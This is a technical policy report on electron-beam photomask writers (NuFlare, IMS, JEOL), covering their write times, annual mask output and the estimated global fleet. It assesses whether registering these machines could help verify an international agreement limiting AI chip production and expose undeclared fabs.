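# Tracking Electron-Beam Mask Writers and Their Vendor Service to Detect Undeclared Chip Production

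## Why an undeclared chip factory needs a mask writer

An electron-beam mask writer draws circuit patterns on glass plates. Chip factories, or fabs, use the finished plates as masters to print the layers of every advanced chip, including the processors that train and run large AI models. Nearly all mask writers come from three makers: NuFlare and JEOL in Japan and IMS Nanofabrication in Austria. A government that wanted to make AI chips in secret would need these plates, and so would need access to a mask writer, either its own or someone else's. Mask writers are therefore a possible place to look for violations of an international agreement limiting AI computing.

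### Printing a chip from masks

The patterned plate is called a photomask, or mask. The industry standard is six inches square and a quarter of an inch thick. Photronics' *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report of a large American mask manufacturer, describes masks as the masters used to transfer circuit patterns onto wafers, the thin slices of silicon that fabs turn into chips.

A scanner does the printing, like a projector that shrinks its picture instead of enlarging it. Light goes through the mask, and optics shrink the pattern and focus it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating (resist). The scanner then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy next to the first, repeating this until copies fill the wafer. The fab processes that layer, for instance by etching away whatever the resist leaves bare, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer. ASML, the Dutch company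 that builds the most advanced scanners, says a whole chip takes 100 or more rounds.

The pattern on the mask is four times as large as the pattern on the chip. This makes the mask easier to draw, because errors shrink along with the picture: an edge that sits 4 nanometres (nm) out of place on the mask lands only 1 nm out of place on the wafer. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the scanners in volume production print features down to 13 nm, which corresponds to 52 nm on the mask. (The newest generation of scanners shrinks the pattern by different amounts in the two directions, so the factor of four no longer holds for both.)

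Scanners use either deep ultraviolet (DUV) or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. DUV light, which has a wavelength of 193 nm in the more advanced machines, passes through a glass mask. EUV light, at 13.5 nm, prints finer features, but every material absorbs it, including glass, so an EUV mask is a mirror. According to *Mask technology*, a chapter of an online textbook on chip manufacturing, about forty double layers of molybdenum and silicon reflect roughly 70% of the light, and an absorbing film on top forms the pattern. Chipmakers have used EUV in volume since 2019 for the critical layers of their leading chips. DUV still prints most layers in a modern device because it is faster and much cheaper per exposure.

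Each layer has its own pattern and needs at least one mask, and all the masks for one chip design make up a mask set. If a pattern is too dense for DUV to print in one exposure, the fab splits it across two or more masks and prints them in turn, which is called multiple patterning. The number of masks in a set therefore depends on the fab's scanners as well as on the chip design.

Public mask counts for advanced chips are estimates. At a conference in 2019, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC showed a chart that gave mask counts for its recent processes only as multiples of the count for its 16 nm process. (Names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" label generations of manufacturing and do not measure anything on the chip; the finest metal lines in the 5 nm process repeat about every 30 nm.) From this chart, SemiWiki, a trade site, estimated 78 masks for 7 nm and 70 for 5 nm, with about 15 of the 70 being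 EUV masks. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the same bars and estimated about 87 and 81. The estimates differ mainly because WikiChip Fuse assumed about 60 masks at 16 nm, while SemiWiki's numbers imply about 54. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* gave 90 to 95 for 7 nm and 75 to 80 for 5 nm. Together, these estimates suggest 78 to 95 masks for a 7 nm-class logic chip and 70 to 81 for a 5 nm-class one.

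The mask count falls from 7 nm to 5 nm because of EUV. TSMC's original 7 nm process used only DUV, and WikiChip Fuse estimated that a 5 nm process without EUV would have taken 115 masks. A secret fab that could not obtain EUV scanners would therefore need more masks for a given chip.

### From design file to finished mask

The mask for one layer of metal wiring begins as a layout file. The chip's designer sends the file to a mask shop, either a merchant such as Photronics, which sells to many customers, or a captive shop that belongs to a chipmaker. Software converts the layout into instructions for the mask writer.

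The shapes in those instructions differ from the ones the designer drew. Light spreads out as it passes the edges of a pattern, which blurs the image on the wafer, so engineers distort the mask pattern in advance to cancel the blur. They also add small helper shapes that sharpen their neighbours without printing themselves. These make the mask writer's task harder than the fourfold enlargement suggests. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins* (2017), the chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected contact holes to measure 55 nm on the EUV masks for 5 nm chips, and the helper shapes only 30 nm.

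The plate arrives from a specialist supplier as a mask blank, which has all its coatings but no pattern. A blank for DUV is typically glass with a film of chrome and a layer of resist that reacts to electrons. A blank for EUV already carries the mirror.

The mask writer holds the blank in a vacuum while a computer steers electrons across it for several hours. The electrons change the resist wherever they strike. A developer then dissolves part of the resist and leaves the rest as a stencil. The shop etches away the chrome that the stencil does not cover and strips off the remaining resist, leaving the pattern in chrome on the plate.

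The shop then inspects the plate against the customer's design data, since a flaw in the mask would reappear on every chip. It repairs any defects, for example by trimming surplus material with a focused beam of electrons or ions. After cleaning the mask, it adds a pellicle if the mask needs one, which is a thin membrane that keeps particles off the pattern. The shop inspects the mask a last time and sends it to the fab, where an operator loads it into a scanner. For much of Photronics' business, the time from order to shipment is one day to three weeks, and customers sometimes want the masks for the first few layers within 24 hours.

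The mask writer is the only machine in this chain that puts the design onto the plate. Developing and etching bring out the pattern the writer has exposed, and repair tools correct small faults in it. A mask shop with every other tool but no writer could not make a new mask. A fab cannot easily do without masks either, because writing directly on wafers with electron beams is still too slow for mass production, according to *Mask technology*.

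### Which masks need an electron beam

Lasers can also expose the resist on a mask blank, and they work well for many layers. According to Semiconductor Engineering, mask shops use laser writers for larger features and less critical layers, and electron-beam writers for the smallest features and most critical layers. In an advanced logic chip, the critical layers are those that shape the transistors, the contacts that connect to them, and the densest wiring just above. The wiring near the top of the chip is far coarser.

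Mask shops have a cost incentive to use laser writers wherever they suffice. Kenji Go, head of the Japanese arm of the Swedish laser-writer maker Mycronic, said in the company's *Semiconductors at scale* in 2024 that an electron-beam writer costs around 50 million euros and needs 6 to 10 hours for a mask that a laser writer finishes in under one. Mycronic's *A New Generation Cost-efficient Laser Mask Writer for Mature Semiconductor Nodes* describes the resulting strategy for chip generations below 100 nm, which is to use lasers as far as possible and keep the electron beam for the most critical masks.

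Go estimates that laser writers produce around 70% of all photomasks, but that figure covers chips of every kind, and most of those masks are for older, coarser designs. It doesn't show the laser-written share of a 7 nm mask set, and none of the three mask-count estimates sorts the masks by type of writer. For a 5 nm set, however, the EUV masks give a minimum number that need an electron beam. They carry the finest patterns, and Willis recalls in *eBeam Initiative*, a history of the industry group of that name, that even the established electron-beam writers fell short of what EUV required, so the industry needed a new generation of them. If SemiWiki's estimate is right, 15 or so of the 70 masks in a 5 nm set are EUV masks and need an electron beam, as do the critical DUV masks.

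The exact share of masks that need an electron-beam writer matters less than whether any do, because a chip works only if the fab prints all of its layers. An organisation with only laser writers could draw many of the masks for a 7 nm-class processor and still be unable to make it.

### The undeclared fab

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, so chips are a natural thing for an agreement to count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches how such a count might work, as an illustration rather than a policy proposal. In the sketch, states report every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory to an international body, with its location and a unique identifier. They also report the machines that make the chips.

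The count fails if a country can produce chips outside it. A declared fab might understate its output or hold unreported machines. A country might also run an undeclared fab, hidden from the body that verifies the agreement. Baker lists several ways to detect such a fab: satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring of what fab suppliers sell, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspicious site.

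Nuclear history gives good reason to take hidden factories seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, at first built its system around the facilities that governments declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, which led governments to strengthen the rules considerably. Every programme behind the missed facilities came to light or ended before it produced a weapon, but the inspectors seldom made the discovery themselves. Baker finds that in three of the four states where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities, the lead came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

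Nuclear inspectors can detect distinctive particles from uranium-enrichment centrifuges at some distance, but Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI, so chip inspectors would lack this aid. However, a few companies dominate the supply chain for high-end chips, whereas uranium and the equipment to process it come from many places. Both differences favour watching the suppliers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, since it required the country to seek approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports.

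Baker writes about chip-making machines in general, and a fab contains many kinds. Mask writers are good candidates for tracking because they are scarce and are needed early in production. Mycronic counts about 500 worldwide, including laser writers. A fab cannot print the first wafer of a new design until the masks exist, so evidence about a mask writer could in principle surface before any chips do.

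However, the mask writer need not be near the fab, because masks are small and easy to transport. Photronics alone supplied about 636 customers in 2025 from eleven plants in Asia, the United States and Europe. Captive mask shops, which chipmakers run for themselves, are harder to monitor. They make most of the world's EUV masks, according to a former head of mask development at Samsung who spoke in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025). An undeclared fab could run a hidden mask writer or obtain masks from a known one.

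The open questions are whether governments could list and monitor the world's electron-beam mask writers, and whether doing so would reveal a hidden fab. No government or international body is publicly known to keep such a register.

However good the register is, it can miss a fab that uses masks written earlier, because masks are reusable. *Mask technology* puts the working life of a single mask at many thousands of wafers, so a fab with a finished mask set can go on printing after the writer has been switched off, sold or scrapped. If a set lasts for 10,000 wafers and each wafer yields 50 good AI processors (both numbers are illustrative), one set would produce 500,000 processors. A state could also afford spare sets. Baas's lecture slides, *Photomasks*, quote a 2016 figure of $8 million to $10 million for a 7 nm set, from the chief technology officer of the chip designer AMD. A government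 could have its masks written before an agreement took effect and store them.

Masks wear out, and EUV masks wear out soonest. Harry Levinson, a lithography specialist on the same Semiconductor Engineering panel, said fabs now order more EUV masks partly because of their short lifetime and partly because fabs need several copies while some are being cleaned and requalified. A hidden fab that relied on EUV would therefore have to replace masks more often than one that printed everything with DUV. New designs also require new masks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Mask Writing Finally Comes Of Age*, the chief executive of IMS said that a redesign can require writing many of a chip's layers again. An undeclared fab that kept up with better AI processors would need a mask writer again for each generation, while one that kept making a single older design would need one again only to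 replace worn or damaged masks.

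## How mask writers work and how many masks one machine can make

A mask writer's output depends mostly on how long it takes to expose one plate. Mask shops use two kinds of electron-beam writer. A variable-shaped-beam writer exposes the pattern one rectangle or triangle at a time, so more complicated patterns take longer. A multi-beam writer sweeps hundreds of thousands of small beams over the plate, switching each on and off separately, and takes about the same time for any pattern. Either kind can usually write a mask for an advanced chip in a day or less, so a hidden fab might need only one machine.

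### The variable-shaped-beam writer

In the 1990s most mask shops drew patterns with a single small spot of electrons. The American company Etec held 80 to 90% of the world market with such machines, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Japan Semiconductor Innovation 50 (T-12 1990s)*. Finer patterns need a smaller spot, which takes far more exposures to fill the same area. Between 1995 and 1998 a Japanese research association developed several improvements, including a beam that changes its shape to suit the pattern. Toshiba Machine, NuFlare's predecessor, used them in a mask writer in 2000, and JEOL also built a mask writer with them.

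An electron gun at the top of a vacuum column heats a crystal until it gives off electrons, and 50,000 volts accelerate them downwards. They pass through a hole in a plate, the first shaping aperture, which gives the beam a square cross-section. Electric fields then shift this square sideways over a second aperture, and only the part that overlaps the second hole gets through. This part is a rectangle whose size depends on the overlap, or a triangle where the second aperture has slanted edges.

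Below the apertures, lenses shrink the shape and focus it on the resist, while further deflectors steer it to the right place. *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-1000 for advanced mask making*, by Matsumoto, Yamashita and colleagues, shows this layout for the EBM-9500, which NuFlare released for 7 nm masks. Its shots measure up to 350 nm across.

The deflectors can steer the beam across only a narrow strip of the plate, 81 micrometres wide in the EBM-9500. A moving stage therefore carries the plate under the column, and the machine writes one strip after another. A pattern 100 mm wide takes about 1,200 strips. Within each strip, the machine directs the beam only to the places that need exposure. Operators usually write the whole pattern more than once, with part of the dose in each pass, so that small placement errors average out.

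The dose is the electric charge that the resist needs per unit of area, in microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²). The beam's current density, in amperes per square centimetre (A/cm²), is the rate at which it delivers that charge. Dividing the first by the second gives the time the beam must stay on for each shot. Between shots the deflectors need a moment to settle at their new voltages. For a pattern written in one pass:

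**write time = number of shots × (dose ÷ current density + settling time) + overhead**

Suppose a mask needs 100 billion shots on a resist with a dose of 40 µC/cm², and the beam delivers 400 A/cm², as in NuFlare's older EBM-8000. Each exposure then lasts 100 nanoseconds. If the beam also takes an assumed 100 nanoseconds to settle before each shot, writing the mask takes about 5.6 hours. Splitting the dose over two passes halves each exposure but doubles the number of times the deflectors must settle, which raises the writing time to 8.3 hours. Overhead, such as loading the plate and calibrating the beam, adds to both figures.

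Complex patterns take longer to write because they need more shots. Exposure time depends on current density, not on shot size, so a 50 nm shot takes as long as a 350 nm shot but covers only 1/49 of the area. Covering all of a 100 × 130 mm field would take about 106 billion of the large shots or 5.2 trillion of the small ones. Real patterns fall between these extremes, with large shots for plain areas and small ones for helper shapes and distorted edges.

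Curved shapes are the hardest for a shaped-beam writer because it has to approximate each curve with many tiny rectangles. Some chipmakers compute the mask pattern backwards from the image they want on the wafer, and this method, known as inverse lithography, often produces curved shapes. When NuFlare designed the EBM-9000, its engineers expected masks for multiple patterning to stay near 300 billion shots and masks with the most complex corrections to pass a trillion. At 200 ns a shot, 300 billion shots take about 17 hours and a trillion take about 56 hours.

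A stronger beam shortens the exposure but not the settling time, so it speeds up mask writing only partly. *EBM-9000* (Takekoshi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2014) describes how NuFlare doubled the current density to 800 A/cm² in the EBM-9000. NuFlare then raised it to 1,200 A/cm² in the EBM-9500. In the worked example, tripling the density from 400 to 1,200 A/cm² cuts the exposure from 100 ns to 33 ns, but the time to write the mask falls by only a third, from 5.6 hours to 3.7.

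Resists have meanwhile become slower, meaning they need a higher dose. Mask makers choose slower resists because electrons arrive at random, and a higher dose reduces the relative variation. At 40 µC/cm², about 1,000 electrons land on a square 20 nm wide, and the number varies by about 3% from one square to the next. At 150 µC/cm², about 3,700 land, and the variation falls to 1.6%. This makes the edges of the pattern smoother, but each exposure takes almost four times as long.

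*MBMW-101* (Klein and Platzgummer, 2016) put the write time for the most complex masks at well over 30 hours, when the industry wanted less than 24. Both authors worked for IMS, which was selling multi-beam writers, so they had an interest in making shaped-beam writers look slow. But NuFlare, which sold shaped-beam writers, also gave 24 hours as the limit that most mask makers asked for, and predicted longer write times for the same two reasons.

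### The multi-beam writer

A multi-beam writer also has a single electron source. Lenses spread its output into a broad parallel beam, which a plate with a grid of 512 × 512 tiny holes divides into 262,144 small beams. The blanking array, directly underneath, is a chip with a hole and a pair of electrodes for each beam. If the chip puts a voltage on a pair, the beam between those electrodes bends slightly and strikes a metal stop further down the column instead of reaching the mask. The other beams go straight through. The machine can give every point its own dose by changing how long each beam stays on.

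The optics below shrink the array 200-fold, from about 16 mm across at the chip to 82 micrometres on the mask. IMS and NuFlare both use this arrangement. The main difference is that NuFlare accelerates the electrons to their full energy, 50 kiloelectronvolts (keV), before they reach the blanking array, while IMS sends them through the array at 5 keV and accelerates them afterwards. The order affects how long the array lasts.

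Neighbouring beams are 160 nm apart on the mask, measured from centre to centre, and in IMS's first commercial machine each beam was 20 nm wide, so at any instant the beams covered one sixty-fourth of the area beneath the array. The stage and a set of shared deflectors move the array relative to the mask so that successive exposures fill the gaps. Every point on the mask passes under a beam, whether that beam is on or off, so an empty area takes as long to write as the most intricate one.

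Klein and Platzgummer tested this on a plate with a written field of 100 × 130 mm, which carried curved patterns, slanted lines and helper shapes down to 20 nm. The machine wrote the plate in under ten hours. This was a manufacturer's demonstration, but two customers had already been running test machines for a year. After IMS upgraded those machines with faster electronics, inspection of several full production plates at the customers' sites found no defects caused by the writer.

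The older method can still be faster for simpler patterns. Matsumoto, Inoue and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-1000*, put the crossover between NuFlare's first multi-beam machine and the EBM-9500 at about 500 billion shots per pass. With a 40 µC/cm² resist and the same assumed settling time of 100 ns, the EBM-9500 would take about 18.5 hours to write one pass of that size.

### Why multi-beam writing takes eight to ten hours

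The beams can deliver only so much charge per second, and this sets a minimum write time:

**minimum time = written area × dose ÷ (number of beams × area of one beam × current density)**

The reported write time for NuFlare's MBM-2000PLUS, released in 2022, is more than three times what its beam current alone would require. NuFlare reports 8.7 hours for a field of 104 × 130 mm with a resist that needs a dose of 150 µC/cm². Exposing the full 135.2 cm² takes about 0.02 coulombs of charge. The machine has 262,144 beams, each 16 nm square, with a current density of 3.2 A/cm². Their combined current is about 2.1 microamperes, which matches NuFlare's own figure and would deliver the charge in 2.6 hours.

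Part of the gap comes from the time needed to send data to the beams. The field contains about 53 trillion 16 nm squares, and the electronics must control the beams at each one. According to *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-2000PLUS* (2022), the write time stays constant for doses up to 170 µC/cm². Below that dose, the write time is limited by how fast the data arrives rather than how fast the beams deliver charge.

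The data path can account for only part of the gap. When IMS made the data path of its first machine ten times faster, the write time fell only from 15 hours to 10. With a total current of 1 microampere and a resist that needs a dose of 100 µC/cm², the minimum write time for that machine was about 3.6 hours.

NuFlare's figures for the preceding model, the MBM-2000, allow a rough estimate of the rest. That machine took 8.7 hours at 130 µC/cm² and 9.5 hours at 150. By the formula, the extra 20 µC/cm² should have added about 0.45 hours, but it added 0.8, or 1.8 times as much. This is probably because the stated dose is nominal. NuFlare's writers give some points a higher dose, for instance to sharpen an edge, and must allow enough time at each step for the highest dose.

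If exposure takes 1.8 times the minimum, about 3.5 of the MBM-2000's 9.5 hours do not depend on the dose. During that time, the stage reverses at the end of each strip, the beams move between positions, and the machine calibrates itself. Using the same 1.8 multiple and 3.5 hours for the MBM-2000PLUS at 170 µC/cm² gives 8.8 hours, close to the reported time.

On this estimate, the 8.7 hours at 150 µC/cm² consist of 2.6 hours of minimum exposure, about 2 hours of allowance for higher doses, 3.5 hours of fixed overhead and half an hour of waiting for data. The split depends on two rounded figures and on the assumption that data did not slow the MBM-2000 at either dose, so parts of it could easily be off by an hour. The reported times are a better guide than the theoretical minimum for estimating how many masks a machine can make.

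### Current models

IMS released the MBMW-301 in 2023 for masks of the 2 nm generation. It has about 590,000 beams, and Lee and Chang (2024) report 50% more throughput than its predecessor, the MBMW-201, in the same writing mode. *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) still presents the 590,000-beam design as the company's latest. It reports that the machine writes EUV masks for 2 nm chips more than ten times as fast as a shaped-beam machine. This comparison comes from IMS itself and covers the kind of mask best suited to multi-beam writing.

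IMS also sells the MBMW-100 Flex for less advanced masks, from the 32 nm generation down to 10 nm. It takes three to five hours per mask, depending on the writing mode.

NuFlare's MBM-3000 also dates from 2023. *Recent progress of multi-beam mask writer MBM-3000* (Aibara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2024) reports twice as many beams as before, each 12 nm wide instead of 16, with a current density of 3.6 A/cm². The machine writes a mask in 10.5 hours with a resist that needs a dose of 200 µC/cm². Because each beam is smaller, doubling their number adds only about 12% to their combined area. According to *Recent advancements of multibeam mask writer MBM-3000* (Oshiro, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024), the smaller beams alone would have lowered productivity, but the stronger electron source makes up for it. *Recent advancement and future plans on electron multi-beam mask writers* (Yasuda, Motosugi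 and colleagues, 2024) reports that NuFlare has tested the machine at several customers' sites as well as its own. The company has since presented the MBM-4000, for the masks of the newest EUV scanners, and the MBM-2000C, for older generations of chips.

The time needed to write a mask has hardly changed since 2016, when IMS's first commercial machine took just under 10 hours. The MBM-2000PLUS took 8.7 hours and the MBM-3000 takes 10.5. The makers have used most of the extra speed for finer beams and slower resists, so about ten hours is still a reasonable estimate for a demanding mask.

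JEOL's own mask writer is a shaped-beam machine. JEOL USA's *JEOL Electron Beam Lithography System* lists the JBX-3050MV, which works at 50,000 volts and takes standard six-inch plates. JEOL also built the stage and vacuum platform for IMS's first multi-beam writers, and Asia Electronics Industry's *Multi-Beam Mask Writer Cuts Tact Time of IC Process* describes the whole MBMW series as a JEOL product. Anyone compiling a register from sales records could therefore count the same machine twice, once under JEOL and once under IMS.

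A register would also have to include older shaped-beam writers such as the EBM-9500, because a hidden fab could make 7 nm-class processors without a multi-beam machine.

### The annual output of one writer

No maker publishes annual output per machine, so the following figures are illustrative calculations. If a writer is available for 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year, an assumed figure, it works for about 7,000 hours. At ten hours a mask, it could write about 700 masks a year. A set of 70 masks, the lowest published estimate for a 5 nm-class chip, would take a little over five weeks, so one machine could write about ten sets a year.

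Few secret AI processor fabs would need ten designs a year. At the earlier illustrative figure of 500,000 processors per mask set, ten sets could print five million processors. Scanners or wafer supply would limit the fab's production long before it used a full year's output from one mask writer.

The table varies the assumptions. Only "good" masks count, meaning those that pass inspection.

| Case | Good masks per year | Time for one set |
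|---|---|---|
| Base case: 10 hours per mask, 80% availability, 70 masks | 700 | 5 weeks |
| One mask in five fails inspection | 560 | 6.5 weeks |
| Slow resist doubles the write time to 20 hours | 350 | 10 weeks |
| Electron beam for 25 critical layers only, laser for the rest | 700 | 2 weeks |
| 7 nm-class set of 95 masks on a shaped-beam writer, 30 hours each | 234 | 21 weeks |
| 20 hours per mask, 50% availability, half of all masks fail | 110 | 33 weeks |

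The last case pessimistically assumes a slow machine that stands idle half the time and a mask shop that ruins half its plates, but a set still takes less than eight months. The shaped-beam case takes about five months, and it is also pessimistic because it assumes that every mask in the set takes as long to write as the slowest ones.

One mask writer can make a 70-mask set in a year unless each good mask takes more than 125 hours of calendar time. The base case is 12.5 hours, so failed masks, slower resists and breakdowns would together have to cut output to below a tenth of the base case before the machine fell short.

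One electron-beam writer is enough even if every layer is critical and needs an electron beam. With fewer critical layers, it finishes sooner. If lasers can write 45 of the 70 masks, the electron-beam writer finishes the other 25 in two weeks, but the operator also needs a laser writer.

The number of designs does change the result. A commercial fab that took on 100 new designs a year, at 70 masks each, would need 7,000 masks and therefore about ten writers. A secret fab has no outside customers and could spend years on one processor. It would need additional masks while developing its process, because engineers print test patterns and correct their mistakes. If this took the equivalent of five full sets in the first year, the writer would be busy for six months. Replacing worn masks takes less time. Replacing 15 EUV masks every three months would take about a month of writing time a year.

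If the operator has only one machine, a breakdown would delay the next design. Electron sources and blanking arrays also wear out, so the machine occasionally needs new parts. But a delay of several weeks would neither stop nor expose a fab that already has its masks.

A register of mask writers would have to be nearly complete, because a single missing machine could supply a hidden fab. Even a complete register would not be enough. A set of seventy masks takes up 10% of one writer's annual capacity, but only 1% of the capacity of a mask shop with ten writers. Such a shop could write an undeclared set without visibly changing its yearly output, so inspectors would need to know which masks each machine had written, and for whom.

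## How many mask writers exist, who makes them and where they are

Mask shops worldwide probably own between 200 and 400 electron-beam mask writers. No public count is known, so this estimate rests mainly on a 2019 industry survey in which mask makers reported how many masks they had produced and how long the writing took. Sales figures and public traces of individual machines help to check the estimate, but neither comes close to a full list.

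### The makers

NuFlare is based in Yokohama. Toshiba bought out the other shareholders in 2020 and delisted the company. NuFlare presented its first multi-beam writer in 2016, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative A voice for the photomask industry during rapid evolution*.

IMS Nanofabrication is in Brunn am Gebirge, outside Vienna. The American chipmaker Intel bought it in 2015. In 2023 Intel agreed to sell about 20% to the investment firm Bain Capital and about 10% to TSMC, and kept the majority. Trojer and colleagues name Intel and TSMC among the leading chipmakers for which fast mask writing is critical. A register that relied on IMS's information would therefore depend on a company partly owned by firms it would have to report on.

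JEOL is listed in Tokyo. If it still supplies the stage and vacuum platform for IMS's machines, as it did for the first ones, nearly every new electron-beam mask writer contains Japanese hardware. The Japanese government could then learn from companies in its jurisdiction about most deliveries.

Smaller companies also make mask writers. The eBeam Initiative (2025), an industry group for electron-beam technology, lists the German company Vistec Electron Beam as a member. Vistec's shaped-beam machines can write on wafers as well as masks, so a register would need a rule for machines that only sometimes make masks.

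Other makers have left the business. Applied Materials, an American equipment company, bought Etec in 2000 and no longer makes electron-beam mask writers. Since Etec once had most of the world market, some of its machines may still be running. They were built for the much coarser chips of the 1990s, so a hidden fab could not use them for the critical layers of a modern AI processor.

### The mask shops

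Chipmakers own most of the world's mask-making capacity. 冠石科技 (2026), the Chinese company Guanshi Technology's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, cites figures from the industry association SEMI that put chipmakers' in-house (captive) mask shops at about 65% of the world market for chip masks and merchants, which make masks for other companies, at 35%. Three merchants held 84% of the merchant market in 2023: Tekscend (formerly Toppan Photomasks) with 38%, Photronics with 32% and Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) with 14%.

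The table gives the main examples by place. Most of these companies are likely to own electron-beam writers, but not every plant has one.

| Place | Chipmakers with their own mask shops | Merchant mask shops |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC | Photronics, Taiwan Mask |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK hynix | Photronics |
| United States | Intel, Micron | Photronics |
| Japan | | Tekscend, DNP |
| Europe | | Tekscend and AMTC in Dresden, Photronics |
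| Mainland China | SMIC | Guanshi, Wuxi Disi |

Captive shops probably have most of the most capable machines. According to Guanshi, Intel, Samsung, TSMC and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC make most of their own masks for chip generations below 28 nm, partly to keep their processes secret. But merchants have multi-beam writers too. Naoya Hayashi of DNP said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key* (2024) that his company received its first one for volume production in 2016. Europe had no multi-beam writers until November 2024, even though IMS is a European company.

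China's merchant shops mostly make coarser masks. Guanshi estimates that about 10% of the masks China uses are made in China, and only 3% of the advanced ones. But several shops are now expanding. Wuxi Disi opened a line for 40 nm masks in July 2024, and work on another mask project, budgeted at 12 billion yuan, began in Anhui province in October 2025. The number of electron-beam writers in China is therefore probably rising, and an estimate based on older data will miss the newest ones.

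### Estimating the fleet from the masks it produces

If the number of masks and the average write time are known, simple arithmetic gives the number of machines:

**machines = masks × share written by electron beam × hours per mask ÷ working hours per machine**

In *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019), eleven captive and merchant mask makers reported 599,536 masks from July 2018 to June 2019. The survey also found that shaped-beam writers produced 30% of these masks and took 8.64 hours per mask on average. That comes to about 180,000 masks and 1.55 million hours of writing. At 80% availability, or about 7,000 hours a year per machine, the eleven companies needed about 220 shaped-beam writers.

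Most of the simplifications make this figure too low:

- Eleven companies are not the whole industry. The survey was anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell who is missing. Of the five leading chipmakers that Trojer and colleagues name, Intel, SK hynix and TSMC are absent from the eBeam Initiative's 2025 member list, and they may not have answered in 2019 either.
- Machines that stand idle or work part-time leave little or no trace in the output. The calculation gives the number of machines needed to do the work, and mask shops may own more.
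- About 6% of masks failed. If the respondents counted only good masks, their machines wrote more plates than the survey shows.
- The calculation leaves out the few multi-beam writers in use at the time.

This estimate could be too high if busy mask shops run their writers for more than 80% of the year. It could also be too high if the average write time counts each company's figure equally, because a small shop with slow, complicated masks would then pull the average up. Write times also change quickly. Semiconductor Digest reported that in one earlier survey, the average for shaped-beam writers rose from 6.8 hours to nearly 8.3 within a year.

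The table changes one assumption at a time. Apart from the earlier survey's write time and the 6% failure rate, the alternatives are illustrative.

| Assumption | Shaped-beam writers |
|---|---|
| Base case: 8.64 hours per mask, 80% availability | 220 |
| 6.8 hours per mask, as in the earlier survey | 175 |
| Machines write for 90% of the year | 195 |
| Machines write for 60% of the year | 295 |
| Respondents left out the 6% of masks that failed | 235 |
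| Respondents made only 80% of the world's electron-beam masks | 275 |

The results depend most on how busy the machines are, and outsiders know very little about that.

The following year's survey, covered in Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative Surveys Report Upbeat Photomask Market Outlook* (2020), was the first to include multi-beam write times. Multi-beam writers averaged about 12 hours per mask, compared with about 8 for shaped-beam writers. The multi-beam average is higher because mask shops use those machines for the most complicated masks. As these masks move to multi-beam machines, a shop can retire several shaped-beam writers for each new machine it buys, so the fleet could shrink while its output grows.

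In the 2025 survey, 88% of industry respondents expected purchases of multi-beam writers to increase over the next three years. This prediction does not include a number of machines.

### Checking the estimate against sales

A second method starts from deliveries:

**installed base = machines delivered per year × years of service**

Sales figures for mask writers are hard to interpret because a company may report revenue for a whole division, which an analyst has to divide by an assumed price to estimate how many machines were sold. The estimate will be too high if sales have been rising and the analyst applies the latest year's figure to the whole period.

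Reversing the method gives the yearly sales needed to sustain a given fleet. Assuming writers last 15 years, makers have to deliver about 15 a year to sustain a fleet of 220, or 27 a year for a fleet of 400. If writers last 20 years, the numbers fall to 11 and 20. Three main makers could plausibly deliver that many.

A market research report from MarketPublishers, *Global Electron Beam Lithography Equipment and Mask Writers Market 2026*, gives a far higher number, putting worldwide production in 2025 at about 248 machines, with an average price of about $7.1 million. At that rate, 15 years of production would amount to some 3,700 machines, more than seven times Mycronic's count of about 500 mask writers of all kinds. Kenji Go of Mycronic put the price of an electron-beam mask writer at around 50 million euros, far above the report's average, so most of the 248 are probably cheaper electron-beam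 tools for laboratories and other uses, which makes the report a poor basis for counting mask writers.

The mask industry's income also limits the size of the fleet. SEMI reported mask revenues of $5.56 billion for 2024, according to Semiconductor Engineering, although the output of captive shops is hard to value. At Go's price of 50 million euros per machine, replacing 220 machines over 15 years would cost about 730 million euros a year, or roughly 15% of those revenues. Replacing 1,000 would take about 70%, leaving too little for blanks, inspection tools and staff. Many older machines cost less, so this check cannot distinguish 200 machines from 400, but it makes 1,000 very unlikely.

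### Finding individual machines in public records

Some machines are easy to find because their owners announce them. In November 2024, Tekscend Photomask (2024) announced that it had installed Europe's first multi-beam mask writer at the Advanced Mask Technology Center (AMTC) in Dresden. The press release gives the maker, the model (the MBMW-100 Flex) and the site, which is most of the information a register entry would need. It also describes the machine as the first of its model in the world.

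Stock-exchange filings give more detail, but they can leave out the most important facts. Guanshi, which makes display components in Nanjing, is building a mask shop in Ningbo and had to justify the project to the exchange before selling new shares to help pay for it. It told the exchange that three mask writers had arrived by the end of 2025. The first electron-beam machine came in July 2024, and a writer for 28 nm masks followed in December 2025. The equipment list gives no makers or models and does not separate laser writers from electron-beam ones.

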